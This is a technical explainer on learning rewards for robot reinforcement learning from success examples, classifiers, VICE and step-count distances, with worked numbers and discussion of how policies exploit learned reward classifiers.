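# Learning Rewards from Goal Examples and Dynamical Distances

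## Goals given as examples instead of a reward formula

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Normally somebody has to write the formula for that score. Since about 2018, researchers, most of them working with robots, have developed methods that don't need one. The user supplies examples of the finished task, such as photographs, and a model learns from them to recognise or predict success. A related group of methods learns how many steps separate a situation from the goal and uses that number as the score.

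In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had a robot arm push a mug onto a coaster. The mug starts in a different place on each attempt, and an attempt succeeds only if the mug ends up completely within the coaster. The controller's only input is an 84-by-84-pixel colour image, so it doesn't receive the arm's joint angles.

In the vocabulary of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the arm and its controller are the agent. At each time step the agent receives a state (here the camera image) and chooses an action (here a small movement of the gripper). The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that maps states to actions. Singh and colleagues treat the image as the state, although it is strictly only an observation, since the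 arm may hide the mug.

The agent tries to get a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy gives the example of γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the end. Getting there in 15 steps gives a return of 0.86, while taking 17 steps gives 0.84, so discounting favours the quicker push.

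Most of the methods below also need the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the mug is to the left of the coaster, pushing it right should have a higher Q-value than pushing it left, although neither push gives an immediate reward. An agent with accurate Q-values can act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value.

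### Why the formula is hard to write

An obvious reward for the mug task is minus the distance between the mug and the coaster. Computing it requires the mug's position, which is not among the 21,168 numbers that make up the image (84 × 84 pixels in three colours). Engineers therefore build a separate vision system or add sensors. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for objects and accelerometers on doors. A new task usually needs new equipment. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) still uses this approach. It locates the target object with colour segmentation and a depth camera, and its reward combines the object's distance from the gripper with bonuses for a firm grasp and for lifting.

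A reward formula that leaves out the object is simpler but can fail completely. For a second task, draping a cloth over a box, Singh and colleagues tried a reward based only on the gripper's distance from its goal position. The arm moved the gripper in a straight line to that position but did not drape the cloth.

Another option is to give a reward of 1 when the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward is unambiguous, but it gives no guidance before the first success, because a mug left a centimetre short scores the same as a mug on the floor. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, had this problem with a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a sparse reward, the arm could learn to grasp a brick and could learn to stack one already in its hand, but it never learned to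 do both in sequence. The same reward was enough when the researchers started each attempt at a random point along a trained controller's successful runs, so the reward was correct but the arm had never reached it before. This method requires a demonstrator or controller that can already do much of the task. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same obstacle in recent robot work.

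The usual answer is reward shaping, which gives partial rewards for progress toward the goal. Popov and colleagues gave the arm a reward of 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it, with smoothly varying amounts in between. The arm learned the whole task, but only after several failures. In one version, it would not stack the brick because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another, it flipped the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the formula rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down, even without stacking. The paper also describes a boat-racing game in which the agent kept circling through the same bonus targets and never finished the race.

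Suppose the mug task gave a reward of 0.25 for every step on which the mug touches the coaster's rim, and 1 for finishing, which ends the attempt. At γ = 0.99, leaving the mug on the rim forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, so the best policy under this formula never finishes the task.

Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designer writes a progress score for every state, and each step adds a reward equal to γ times the score after the step minus the score before it. Over a whole run, these added rewards cancel except for the terms from the first and last states, so loitering and circling earn nothing extra. But the designer still has to write the progress score, which for the mug again requires knowing where the mug is.

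### What a user can supply instead

A demonstration of a pushing task records the whole push, with the action taken at every image. It shows at least one way to do the task but does not mark which parts matter, so an unnecessary detour looks as deliberate as the final nudge. Demonstrations are also laborious to collect, since somebody has to guide the arm by hand or operate it remotely. A person with two hands may also use movements that one arm cannot copy. Lecture slides from Stanford CS 224R's *Learning Rewards* report an experiment that used the same 50 demonstrations in two ways. Copying their actions gave a 26% success rate. Training a classifier on their final images and using it as the reward for reinforcement learning gave 62%. The reinforcement learner also had the demonstrations in its memory and practised on its own, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the classifier alone.

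Specifying the goal with a single photograph of the mug on the coaster takes much less work. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the reward is 1 when the current state equals the goal state. Two camera images almost never match pixel for pixel, so the method needs some measure of similarity or distance. A single photograph doesn't show whether that measure should ignore details such as the direction of the handle, the shadows or the position of the arm. Singh and colleagues give the example of a bookshelf with several empty slots. If the goal image shows the book in one slot, the robot has to use that slot wherever it starts. Their robot, trained on examples of the book in two different slots, usually chose the nearer one.

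**Success examples** are states in which the task is already done, without the actions that led there. Singh and colleagues used 80 images for the mug. Because the images differ, they show what may vary, which a single photograph cannot. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, describe such a set as answering the question "What would the world look like if the task were solved?" The user need not be able to do the task reliably. Eysenbach (2021), in *Recursive Classification*, a plainer account of the same work, notes that even somebody quite bad at the task can look back and pick out the few moments when it happened to be done. The set doesn't show how to get there, what failure looks like, or how reliably each pictured state counts as success.

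In preference learning, a person watches two attempts and picks the better one. The person needs no example of success and can favor partial progress, such as a mug that ended closer to the coaster. But each answer carries little information, and early in training both attempts may be equally bad. Singh and colleagues compare their own 25 to 75 yes-or-no labels per task with the roughly one thousand comparisons in an earlier preference experiment, which ran in simulation. The ratio is only a rough guide because the tasks were different and Singh's robot also started with 80 success images. People can also be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it. A classifier using the same camera could make the same mistake.

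### What an ideal classifier computes

Most methods that learn from success examples train a classifier, a model that takes a state and outputs a number c between 0 and 1. The training data consist of positives (the success examples) and negatives (states labelled "not success"). A given state has probability p₊ among the positives and p₋ among the negatives.

With equally many of each, the standard training objective (cross-entropy) amounts to choosing, for every state, the c that maximises

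p₊ log c + p₋ log(1 − c).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p₊/c = p₋/(1 − c), and therefore

c = p₊/(p₊ + p₋).

The odds, c/(1 − c), are then exactly p₊/p₋. This is the density ratio: how many times likelier the state is among the positives than among the negatives. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove the result for a pair of networks in which one produces artificial data and the other learns to tell them from real data. Some invented numbers for the mug show how it behaves:

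| Image | p₊ | p₋ | Output c | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug inside the coaster | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Gripper hides the mug | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Mug slightly over the rim (a few slipped into the examples) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the classes are unequal, the odds are multiplied by the ratio of positives to negatives. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) also notes this correction. With 80 positives and 8,000 negatives, the odds in the top row fall from 4 to 0.04 and the output falls from 0.80 to about 0.04. Multiplying the odds by 100 recovers the density ratio.

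The value of c depends on the negatives as much as on the positives, so it is not the probability that the mug is on the coaster. If images of the mug inside the coaster became more common among the negatives, raising p₋ from 0.05 to 0.20, the output for the top row would drop from 0.80 to 0.50, although nothing about the mug had changed. This matters as soon as the negatives come from the robot's own attempts and those attempts begin to succeed.

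The formula is also undefined (0/0) for states that appear in neither set. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that their classifier does not need to be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number for these states, and a policy trained to maximize reward may find the ones where that number is wrongly high. This problem is called classifier exploitation.

### Learning from old experience

Practice on a real arm is slow. The mug experiment took 6,200 steps, or about 90 minutes. At that pace, a method that needed a million steps would take about ten days of continuous practice.

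An on-policy method learns only from data collected by the current policy and discards them once the policy changes. An off-policy method can also learn from the experience of earlier policies or of people. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it, so the same step can be used in many updates.

Off-policy methods usually rely on bootstrapping, which trains a model's prediction for one state on its own prediction for the next. The Q-function's training target is the reward for the current step plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. With γ = 0.99, if the reward is 0 and the highest Q-value in the next state is 0.86, the target is 0.99 × 0.86 ≈ 0.85. Information about a success can therefore spread backwards one step at a time, without waiting for whole attempts to finish, but prediction errors spread the same way.

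### Recognising success or counting steps

The classifier can serve as either the reward or the Q-function. As the reward, it estimates the probability that the current state is a success. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses the logarithm of this probability as the reward. VICE, a method from 2018, keeps retraining such a classifier on states that the policy visits. As the Q-function, the classifier estimates whether success will come later, so no separate reward is needed. The method of Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov uses a classifier this way, as does *C-Learning* (2020) for single goal states.

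Counting the steps to a goal is the older idea. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG-learning, short for "distance to goal". In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling restates the problem as one with a named goal and no reward function. The algorithm learns DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. The value is 0 if s is the goal. Otherwise it is 1 plus the expected distance from the next state, assuming the best action there. This is bootstrapping with step counts in place of rewards. If the best route from the next state takes nine steps, the estimate for the current state moves towards ten.

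Each movement also provides information about every possible goal, not only the one the agent was pursuing, so Kaelbling's algorithm can update its estimates for all goals after each step. On problems where the goal kept changing, it needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning.

The algorithm's drawback was its memory use, because it kept a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves needs 40,000 entries, and such a table is infeasible for camera images. In the later form of the idea, dynamical distances, a neural network estimates the number of steps between two states.

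## A success classifier trained once, and how policies fool it

The simplest way to turn success examples into a reward is to train a classifier once and then keep it frozen. Stanford CS 224R teaches the method in three steps: collect images of success and failure, train a binary classifier to tell them apart, and run reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward. For the mug task, somebody would move the arm by remote control and label each camera image 1 if the mug sits inside the coaster and 0 if it doesn't. Each time the arm moves during practice, the classifier takes the new image, and its output p, or some function of p, becomes the reward for that step.

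Freezing the classifier keeps the reward for each image fixed, so an off-policy learner can reuse old steps from its replay buffer without recalculating their rewards. But the user has to supply failures as well as successes before seeing what the policy will try.

### Probability or logarithm

Using p itself as the reward is close to using a sparse reward, because p is tiny almost everywhere except at the goal. The logarithm spreads those tiny values out. The invented numbers below compare a classifier whose output rises gradually towards the coaster with one with a sharp boundary.

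| Mug's distance from the coaster | Gradual: p | Gradual: log p | Sharp: p | Sharp: log p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 5 cm | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 1 cm | 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |
| On the coaster | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.999999 | 0.0 |

With the gradual classifier, pushing the mug from 10 cm to 5 cm raises p by only 0.0009, which is easily lost in the errors of the Q-function. The same push raises log p by 2.3. Every tenfold increase in p adds 2.3 to log p, however small p is, so the logarithm can guide the arm long before the first success.

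The training objective does not require this slope. The images at 10 cm and 5 cm are both labelled 0, and an ideal classifier would output 0 for both. The slope exists because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar images and because training stops before the outputs reach their extremes. Training longer can remove it, as can adding failures that look almost like successes, since the network then has to switch from 0 to 1 within a centimetre. With the sharp classifier, the logarithm of p is as flat as p everywhere short of the coaster.

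The two rewards also differ if success ends the attempt. Under the reward p, leaving the mug forever at a spot where p = 0.4 gives a discounted return of 40 at γ = 0.99, so the policy has an incentive never to finish, as with the bonus for touching the rim. Under log p, the same spot gives a reward of −0.92 per step, and finishing ends the penalty. A third option is a reward of 1 when p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This removes the incentive to hover below the threshold, but it also removes all guidance on the way there.

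### Why high accuracy is not enough

The classifier's output is unreliable for states unlike its training images. If the arm can reach 100,000 distinct states, nearly all of them failures, and the classifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of those failures, there will be about 100 false positives.

This classifier is right on 99.9% of failures drawn at random, so a test on 1,000 such images has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of finding no false positives. But reinforcement learning doesn't draw states at random. Each update makes the actions that led to high reward more likely, so if the arm reaches a false positive once by chance, it will go there more often afterwards. Eventually every attempt may end there, which would raise the error rate on final states from 0.1% to 100% without any change to the classifier.

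A false positive can be more rewarding than real success even when both get the same score, because discounting favors rewards that arrive sooner. Suppose pushing the mug onto the coaster takes 60 steps, while reaching an odd arm pose that scores equally well takes 10. At γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.55 after 60 steps and 0.90 after 10, so a perfect learning algorithm would choose the odd pose.

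Test error averages the classifier's mistakes, weighted by how often each state appears in the test set. Exploitation depends on the mistakes at the states the policy ends up visiting, and the policy shifts towards states the classifier scores highly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that accuracy on existing records doesn't ensure reliability once optimisation drives the policy into new states. The problem extends beyond small classifiers. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training against general-purpose visual reward models increased wrong-object failures as well as successes.

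The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since real errors cluster. All 100 false positives might be variants of one pose that the arm can hardly reach, or they might be right next to its starting position. Test-set accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases.

### The pushing case

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows a policy exploiting its reward classifier on a robot at Berkeley. The task was to push a green object onto a red marker. In the recording, the classifier's success probability reaches 1.0 even though the object is not on the marker. The policy had learned an odd arm movement that was absent from the training failures. Anyone looking only at the reward would have thought the robot had learned the task. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because a score of 1.0 passes any threshold below 1.

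Singh concludes that the failure examples would have to cover every part of the space that the robot might visit. A person probably couldn't collect such a set. An arm with seven joints, each with ten distinguishable positions, has ten million poses even if the object and lighting stay fixed.

An early attempt to reduce the labelling work ran into the same problem. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, trained a network on successes and failures from many tasks, so that it could adapt to a new task from five success images and no failures. To limit false positives, they gave no reward when the classifier's score was below a threshold chosen on separate validation tasks. On a simulated rope that the gripper had to bend into a given shape, the policies ended at a median distance of 0.27 from the target, compared with 0.16 when the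 reward used the rope's true position. In most of the tasks where a policy did badly, it had still maximised the classifier's score. Xie and colleagues concluded that the policies were exploiting the classifier's inaccuracies, and suggested collecting new negatives and retraining, as VICE does.

### Frozen classifiers on current robots

Even so, the method is still in use, and some of the best results in real-robot learning rely on it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that learned to insert memory cards (RAM), fit a timing belt and assemble a shelf. For each task, an operator steers the robot and presses a button whenever the task is done, which typically gives 200 positive and 1,000 negative images in about five minutes. A small network on top of a pretrained image model then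 learns to predict the labels in 100 training iterations. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for gripper actions in tasks that involve grasping.

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Variation in starting position | Robot training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAM insertion | 97% | 4 cm, 6° | 1.5 hours |
| Solid-state drive assembly | 95% | 2 cm, 1° | 1 hour |
| Car dashboard assembly | 98% | 2 cm | 2 hours |
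| Timing belt assembly | 96% | 2 cm | 6 hours |
| Handing an object between two arms | 99% | none | 2.5 hours |

The trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each of these tasks. Imitation learning with the same number of attempts and a comparable amount of human correction averaged about 50% success across all the tasks. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person rather than a classifier judged each attempt.

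These accuracies seem far too low given the argument above. The RAM policy trained on 32,000 recorded steps. If the classifier's 3% errors were all false positives scattered evenly over those steps, there would have been 960, and the policy should have found an easy one. The errors were probably not scattered evenly. Many may have been false negatives, and others may have come from the moment when the card is almost fully in, where the label depends on exactly when the operator pressed the button. A policy that pursues that kind of false positive has nearly done the task, so a little more practice or a human correction can finish it. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes.

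The operators also look for false positives before the policy starts training. HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough*, a user guide, recommends collecting two to three times as many negatives as positives, including half-finished insertions, insertions in the wrong place and the card held right beside the slot. The operator then records 20 demonstrations with the classifier switched on. False positives are easy to notice because an attempt ends as soon as the classifier reports success, so the robot stops and resets while the card is still in the air. The operator records more images of that situation, labels them as failures and retrains the classifier. The guide recommends this over raising the threshold, and also suggests adding a camera or using a closer crop if the images don't clearly show the difference between success and failure.

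This check finds only the false positives along routes a person takes. In its first minutes of training, a policy moves almost at random and can reach poses that no operator would think of. HIL-SERL partly addresses this by having someone watch the training and take over when the policy repeats a mistake.

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, followed the same method with more data. They trained a classifier for each of four insertion tasks on about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives, including many near-misses such as a card seated unevenly or touching the wrong slot. They froze each classifier before policy training and gave a reward only when its output exceeded 0.85. Over 100 trials per run, success rates were between 98% and 100%. HIL-SERL's original controller, with the same type of reward, reached only 88% on RAM insertion and 85% on fitting a busbar, a metal part that carries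 current. Replacing only the controller raised these rates to 99% and 98%, which suggests that the frozen classifier had not limited the results.

Other groups use similar rewards. *Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains binary classifiers on images from a remotely operated robot hand, and RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)* describes how to train an image-based reward model for a real arm.

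### When a frozen classifier is enough

A narrow workspace helps most directly because it leaves fewer states for the classifier to label correctly. HIL-SERL confines the gripper to a box around the task, and PAKT starts each attempt within 2 cm of a fixed position in each horizontal direction. Wrist cameras and tight crops also remove much of the background. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the starting conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

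Human guidance matters too. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL scored 0% on all three tasks tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it reached 100% on flipping an object in a pan, 48% on RAM insertion and 0% on the dashboard task. Luo and colleagues don't report whether any of these failures involved false positives, and a policy that never reached the sparse reward would produce the same zeros. But guidance should also reduce exploitation of the classifier, because the Q-function learns from real successes early on and the policy is less likely to wander.

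Near-miss negatives make the classifier harder to fool, but they also sharpen its boundary, which removes any shaping that log p could have provided. HIL-SERL and PAKT can do without that shaping because people show the robot how to reach the goal. A robot practising alone would have to reach the goal by chance.

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) let objects move by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and did not restrict rotation. Tripling the range along three axes gives 27 times the volume and, at a constant error rate, 27 times as many false positives. Citing Luo and colleagues, they note that a classifier with up to 95% precision offline, meaning that 95% of the images it accepts are real successes, can still produce many false positives and false negatives once the robot is running.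 They therefore have the operator correct wrong labels with a foot pedal during training, and each correction triggers a retraining of the classifier. Their ablation experiments tested the parts of the policy's objective but not the classifier, so the results don't show how much this retraining contributed.

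## VICE: retraining the classifier against the policy

Zhao and colleagues needed an operator with a foot pedal to catch the classifier's mistakes during training. An older method, VICE, needs no operator, and the user supplies only success examples. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) label every state the current policy visits as "not success" and keep retraining the classifier on those labels while the policy learns. If the arm finds an odd pose that the classifier wrongly accepts, the arm returns to that pose more often, so the pose appears more often among the negatives and its score falls.

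This causes a problem once the policy can do the task, because it then visits successful states, and VICE labels those "not success" too. How much harm the wrong labels do depends on what the loop optimises, which takes some mathematics to work out.

### Reward as the probability of an event

In VICE, the agent tries to make an event happen, such as the mug being on the coaster. The variable e is 1 at a time step if the event happens then and 0 if it doesn't. A model gives p(e = 1 | s, a), the probability of the event in state s with action a, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The agent never has to observe the event. Fu and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which gets no confirmation that a room is clean and has to estimate whether it is.

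The user also chooses when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues call this choice a query and describe three:

- ALL: the event should happen at every step, as in balancing or avoiding collisions.
- AT: it should happen at one given step, such as the last.
- ANY: it should happen at least once before the attempt ends.

Suppose an attempt lasts three steps and the agent can follow one of two plans. Plan A holds the mug at a doubtful spot for all three steps, while plan B leaves it off the coaster for two steps and then places it properly.

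| | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event probability at each step | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.99 |
| ALL | 0.216 | 0.0025 |
| AT the third step | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| ANY | 0.936 | 0.991 |

The ALL value is the product of the three probabilities. The ANY value is 1 minus the chance of the event never happening, which for plan A is 1 − 0.4³. Plan A is far better under ALL and worse under ANY, although the event probabilities are the same in both rows.

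A learning algorithm computes these values backwards from the end of the attempt. Here Q(s, a) is the logarithm of the probability that the query will be satisfied from this step on, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible next states. The backup for ALL is

Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)],

and for ANY it is

Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) · E[exp V(s′)] ).

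V is a soft maximum of Q over the actions: V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da. The ALL backup adds a log-probability at every step, so it is ordinary reinforcement learning with log p as the reward, plus a bonus for keeping the actions varied. AT uses the same equation but gives the reward only at the chosen step. The ANY backup is new. With the actions fixed, plan B has a probability of 0.99 at the third step, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9905 at the second, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9905 = 0.991 at the first. Early failures hardly matter because a later success makes up for them.

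When the world is partly random, these backups are too optimistic because they treat lucky outcomes as something the agent could bring about. Fu and colleagues therefore derive a second version that keeps the dynamics fixed and lets only the policy change.

The ANY formula has its own weakness, which is that it multiplies the chances of missing at each step as if the steps were independent. If the model gives a doubtful image a probability of 0.4 and the arm holds the mug still for ten steps, ANY rises to 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994. But because the mug hasn't moved, any error the model makes about the image is repeated at all ten steps.

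Fu and colleagues first tested whether the queries change behaviour by using hand-written event probabilities that fell off exponentially with distance from the goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner had to reach a target position. In Lobber, a robot arm had to throw a block to a target. Each figure comes from five trials.

| Task | Query | Average distance | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
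| HalfCheetah | ANY | 1.35 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah | ALL | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| HalfCheetah | Random policy | 8.95 | 5.41 |
| Lobber | ANY | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Lobber | ALL | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Lobber | Random policy | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The average distances are nearly equal, and ANY comes closer to the target at its best moment. However, the HalfCheetah row for ALL can't be right as printed, because the smallest distance in a run cannot exceed that run's average. That leaves only Lobber, where the gap of 0.11 is smaller than the spread between trials (about 0.2 for each query). The videos show the difference more clearly. Fu and colleagues describe the ANY policy as throwing the block through the goal, while the ALL policy makes a short toss that leaves the block nearby but reaches the goal less often. So the choice of query matters. Neither behaviour would suit someone who wanted the block to land on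 the target and stay there, though the AT query comes closest to that.

### The retraining loop

For the mug, nobody can write down the event probability, so VICE learns it from success examples. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train a classifier to tell the success examples from these recordings.
3. Update the policy, using a reward computed from the classifier.

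A classifier trained in this way is called a discriminator. VICE takes its form from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for inferring a reward from full demonstrations:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. The program already knows this number, so the network only has to learn f. Since 1 − D = π/(exp f + π), dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominators and leaves exp f / π. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

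log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

If exp f is 0.3 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.1, then D = 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The term −log π is larger for actions the policy rarely takes. Its average over actions is the policy's entropy, the same bonus for varied actions that appeared in the ALL backup. The other term, f, is meant to represent log p(e = 1 | s, a).

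VICE differs from AIRL in the positive examples it needs. AIRL needs whole demonstrations, which in terms of events means that the expert triggers the event at every step. Under AT or ANY, the event needs to happen only once, so examples of that moment are enough.

In 2018, VICE still had two practical problems. Its discriminator takes an action as input, so each success example needs an action, which a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't include. VICE also learns on-policy, which makes it slow on a real robot. Singh and colleagues later solved both by drawing the missing actions from the current policy and taking the negative examples from the replay buffer.

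### Results on three simulated tasks

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a frozen classifier and with the true success signal, which is 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The frozen classifier was trained on the same success states as VICE and an equal number of states from a policy that moved at random. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze that the policy sees from above as a 64-by-64-pixel image. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a spot 3 metres away. In Pusher, an arm with seven joints pushes a cylinder to a target, with images, joint angles and joint velocities as input. The table gives the final distance to the goal under the ALL query, averaged over five trials, with the spread between trials in brackets.

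| Task | Success states | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE did about as well under ANY, with 0.23, 0.62 and 0.11. The frozen classifier did worse on Ant under ANY, where the robot ended 3.93 from the goal on average, farther than it had started. On Pusher, the policy trained on the frozen classifier drove the classifier's score to its limit without moving the object to the target, the same exploitation that Singh saw on the real arm.

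A learned reward can beat the true one because the true reward is sparse, while the learned one rises on the way to the goal. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the positions of the block and the arm. When exploration is easy, the extra guidance helps little, and errors in the learned reward only hurt performance. In Maze, the point easily finds the goal region by chance, and VICE ended almost twice as far from the goal as training on the true signal did (0.20 against 0.11). Its results also varied much more from trial to trial.

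The frozen classifier in this comparison was weak. Its negatives came from random movement, and an ant that barely leaves its starting point gives no examples of nearly reaching the goal. HIL-SERL, which *Physical AI* discusses alongside VICE, uses hand-picked near misses. The 2018 experiments show that the policy's own states make much better negatives than random ones, but they don't compare VICE with careful human labelling.

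VICE also needed many steps. For Ant and Pusher, it was set to run 1,000 rounds with batches of 10,000, or ten million steps. At the pace of the real mug experiment, that would take about 100 days.

### Successful states in the negatives

VICE takes its negatives from the policy, so successful states can be labeled as negatives. If each training batch contains equally many positives and negatives, an ideal classifier outputs c = p₊/(p₊ + p₋), where p₊ is a state's share of the examples and p₋ is the share of the policy's time spent in that state. The output for a successful state is therefore at least 0.5 only if p₋ is no larger than p₊. Stanford CS 224R omits this condition and says that balanced batches are enough to keep the output at 0.5 or above.

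Suppose the mug can end up on the coaster with its handle pointing in any of ten directions, and each direction appears in 10% of the examples. A policy has learned to finish with the handle pointing left. The next table shows how the score of that successful state changes as the policy spends more time in it.

| Policy's time in this state | Output c | Reward, log c − log(1 − c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
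| 1% | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.20 | −1.4 |
| 100% | 0.09 | −2.3 |

The last row is 0.1/(0.1 + 1). In every row, the mug is on the coaster and the batches are balanced. The reward falls only because this state is more common in the policy's visits than in the examples.

The course's answer does hold if the classifier cannot tell the ten directions apart, for instance because the camera doesn't show the handle. The ten states then merge into one with p₊ = 1. The policy's share can't exceed 1, so the output can't fall below 0.5. The answer can fail when the classifier picks up details that have nothing to do with success, and raw images contain many such details.

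The log-odds reward is positive only in states that are more likely among the examples than under the policy. In *PDM*, a paper on training humanoid robots, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that maximising the total reward amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy's states to the examples. This divergence is the average of log(p₋/p₊) over the states that the policy visits, and it is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the ideal policy for this objective visits states with the same distribution as the examples.

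This can favour a less reliable policy. Suppose that 1% of the examples are mislabelled failures and that the ten handle directions share the other 99% equally. One policy always puts the mug on the coaster with the handle to the left. Its divergence is log(1/0.099) = 2.3. Another policy covers all ten directions equally but spends 20% of its time in the mislabelled failure state. Its divergence is

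0.8 × log(0.08/0.099) + 0.2 × log(0.20/0.01) = 0.43.

A lower divergence is better, so the objective ranks the policy that fails a fifth of the time above the one that never fails.

Fu and colleagues did not set out to match the spread of the examples, and their derivation explains how it happens anyway. They want f to equal log p(e = 1 | s, a), apart from a constant. That would follow if the negatives were spread evenly over all states. The real negatives come from the states that the policy visits, and an appendix of the paper concedes that they are therefore biased. For an ideal discriminator, comparing D with the density ratio gives

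f(s, a) = log p₊(s, a) − log p₋(s),

where p₋(s) is again the policy's share of time in state s. Early in training, when the policy wanders widely, the second term varies little and f mostly reflects the examples. As the policy settles on one way of doing the task, the term grows and lowers the reward for precisely that way.

The theoretical papers disagree about what AIRL's discriminator optimises. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) derives the KL result for AIRL. *f-IRL* (2020) objects that the derivation assumes an ordinary discriminator. With AIRL's special form, a fully trained f would depend on the current policy, so it could not be the fixed reward that AIRL is supposed to recover. The objection is correct about f, but the log-odds of a fully trained discriminator are the same density ratio in either form. Both papers therefore imply that the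 reward changes with the policy. Changing the reward formula doesn't remove this dependence. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the rewards that correspond to three common divergences, and each is an increasing function of that ratio alone.

The published algorithm also differs from the theory in which states it compares with the examples. For the ANY query, the derivation uses the policy's states when the event first happens, while the algorithm trains the discriminator on whole runs, including the way to the goal. The success examples never show the mug halfway across the table, so no policy that starts there can match them exactly. However, training on whole runs does soften the penalty for success. A policy that needs 60 of its 100 steps to reach the coaster spends only 40% of its time in the successful state, so the discriminator's output there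 is 0.20 instead of 0.09.

An ideal discriminator would still rank all these successes above failures that the policy visits, because a state absent from the examples has p₊ = 0. But a real network might give 0.3 to an unfamiliar failure. That failure would outscore a success at 0.09, so the policy would earn more reward by leaving the coaster. After enough visits, the failure's score drops and the policy may return to the coaster. This cycle could continue even if the code has no errors.

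The experiments of Fu and colleagues could not show much of this because they measured the distance to a single goal position. A policy that reaches the goal in one stereotyped way scores the same as one that matches the examples. The bookshelf task of Singh and colleagues is also inconclusive. The robot preferred the nearer slot and started from random positions, so it may have used each slot about as often as it appeared in the examples.

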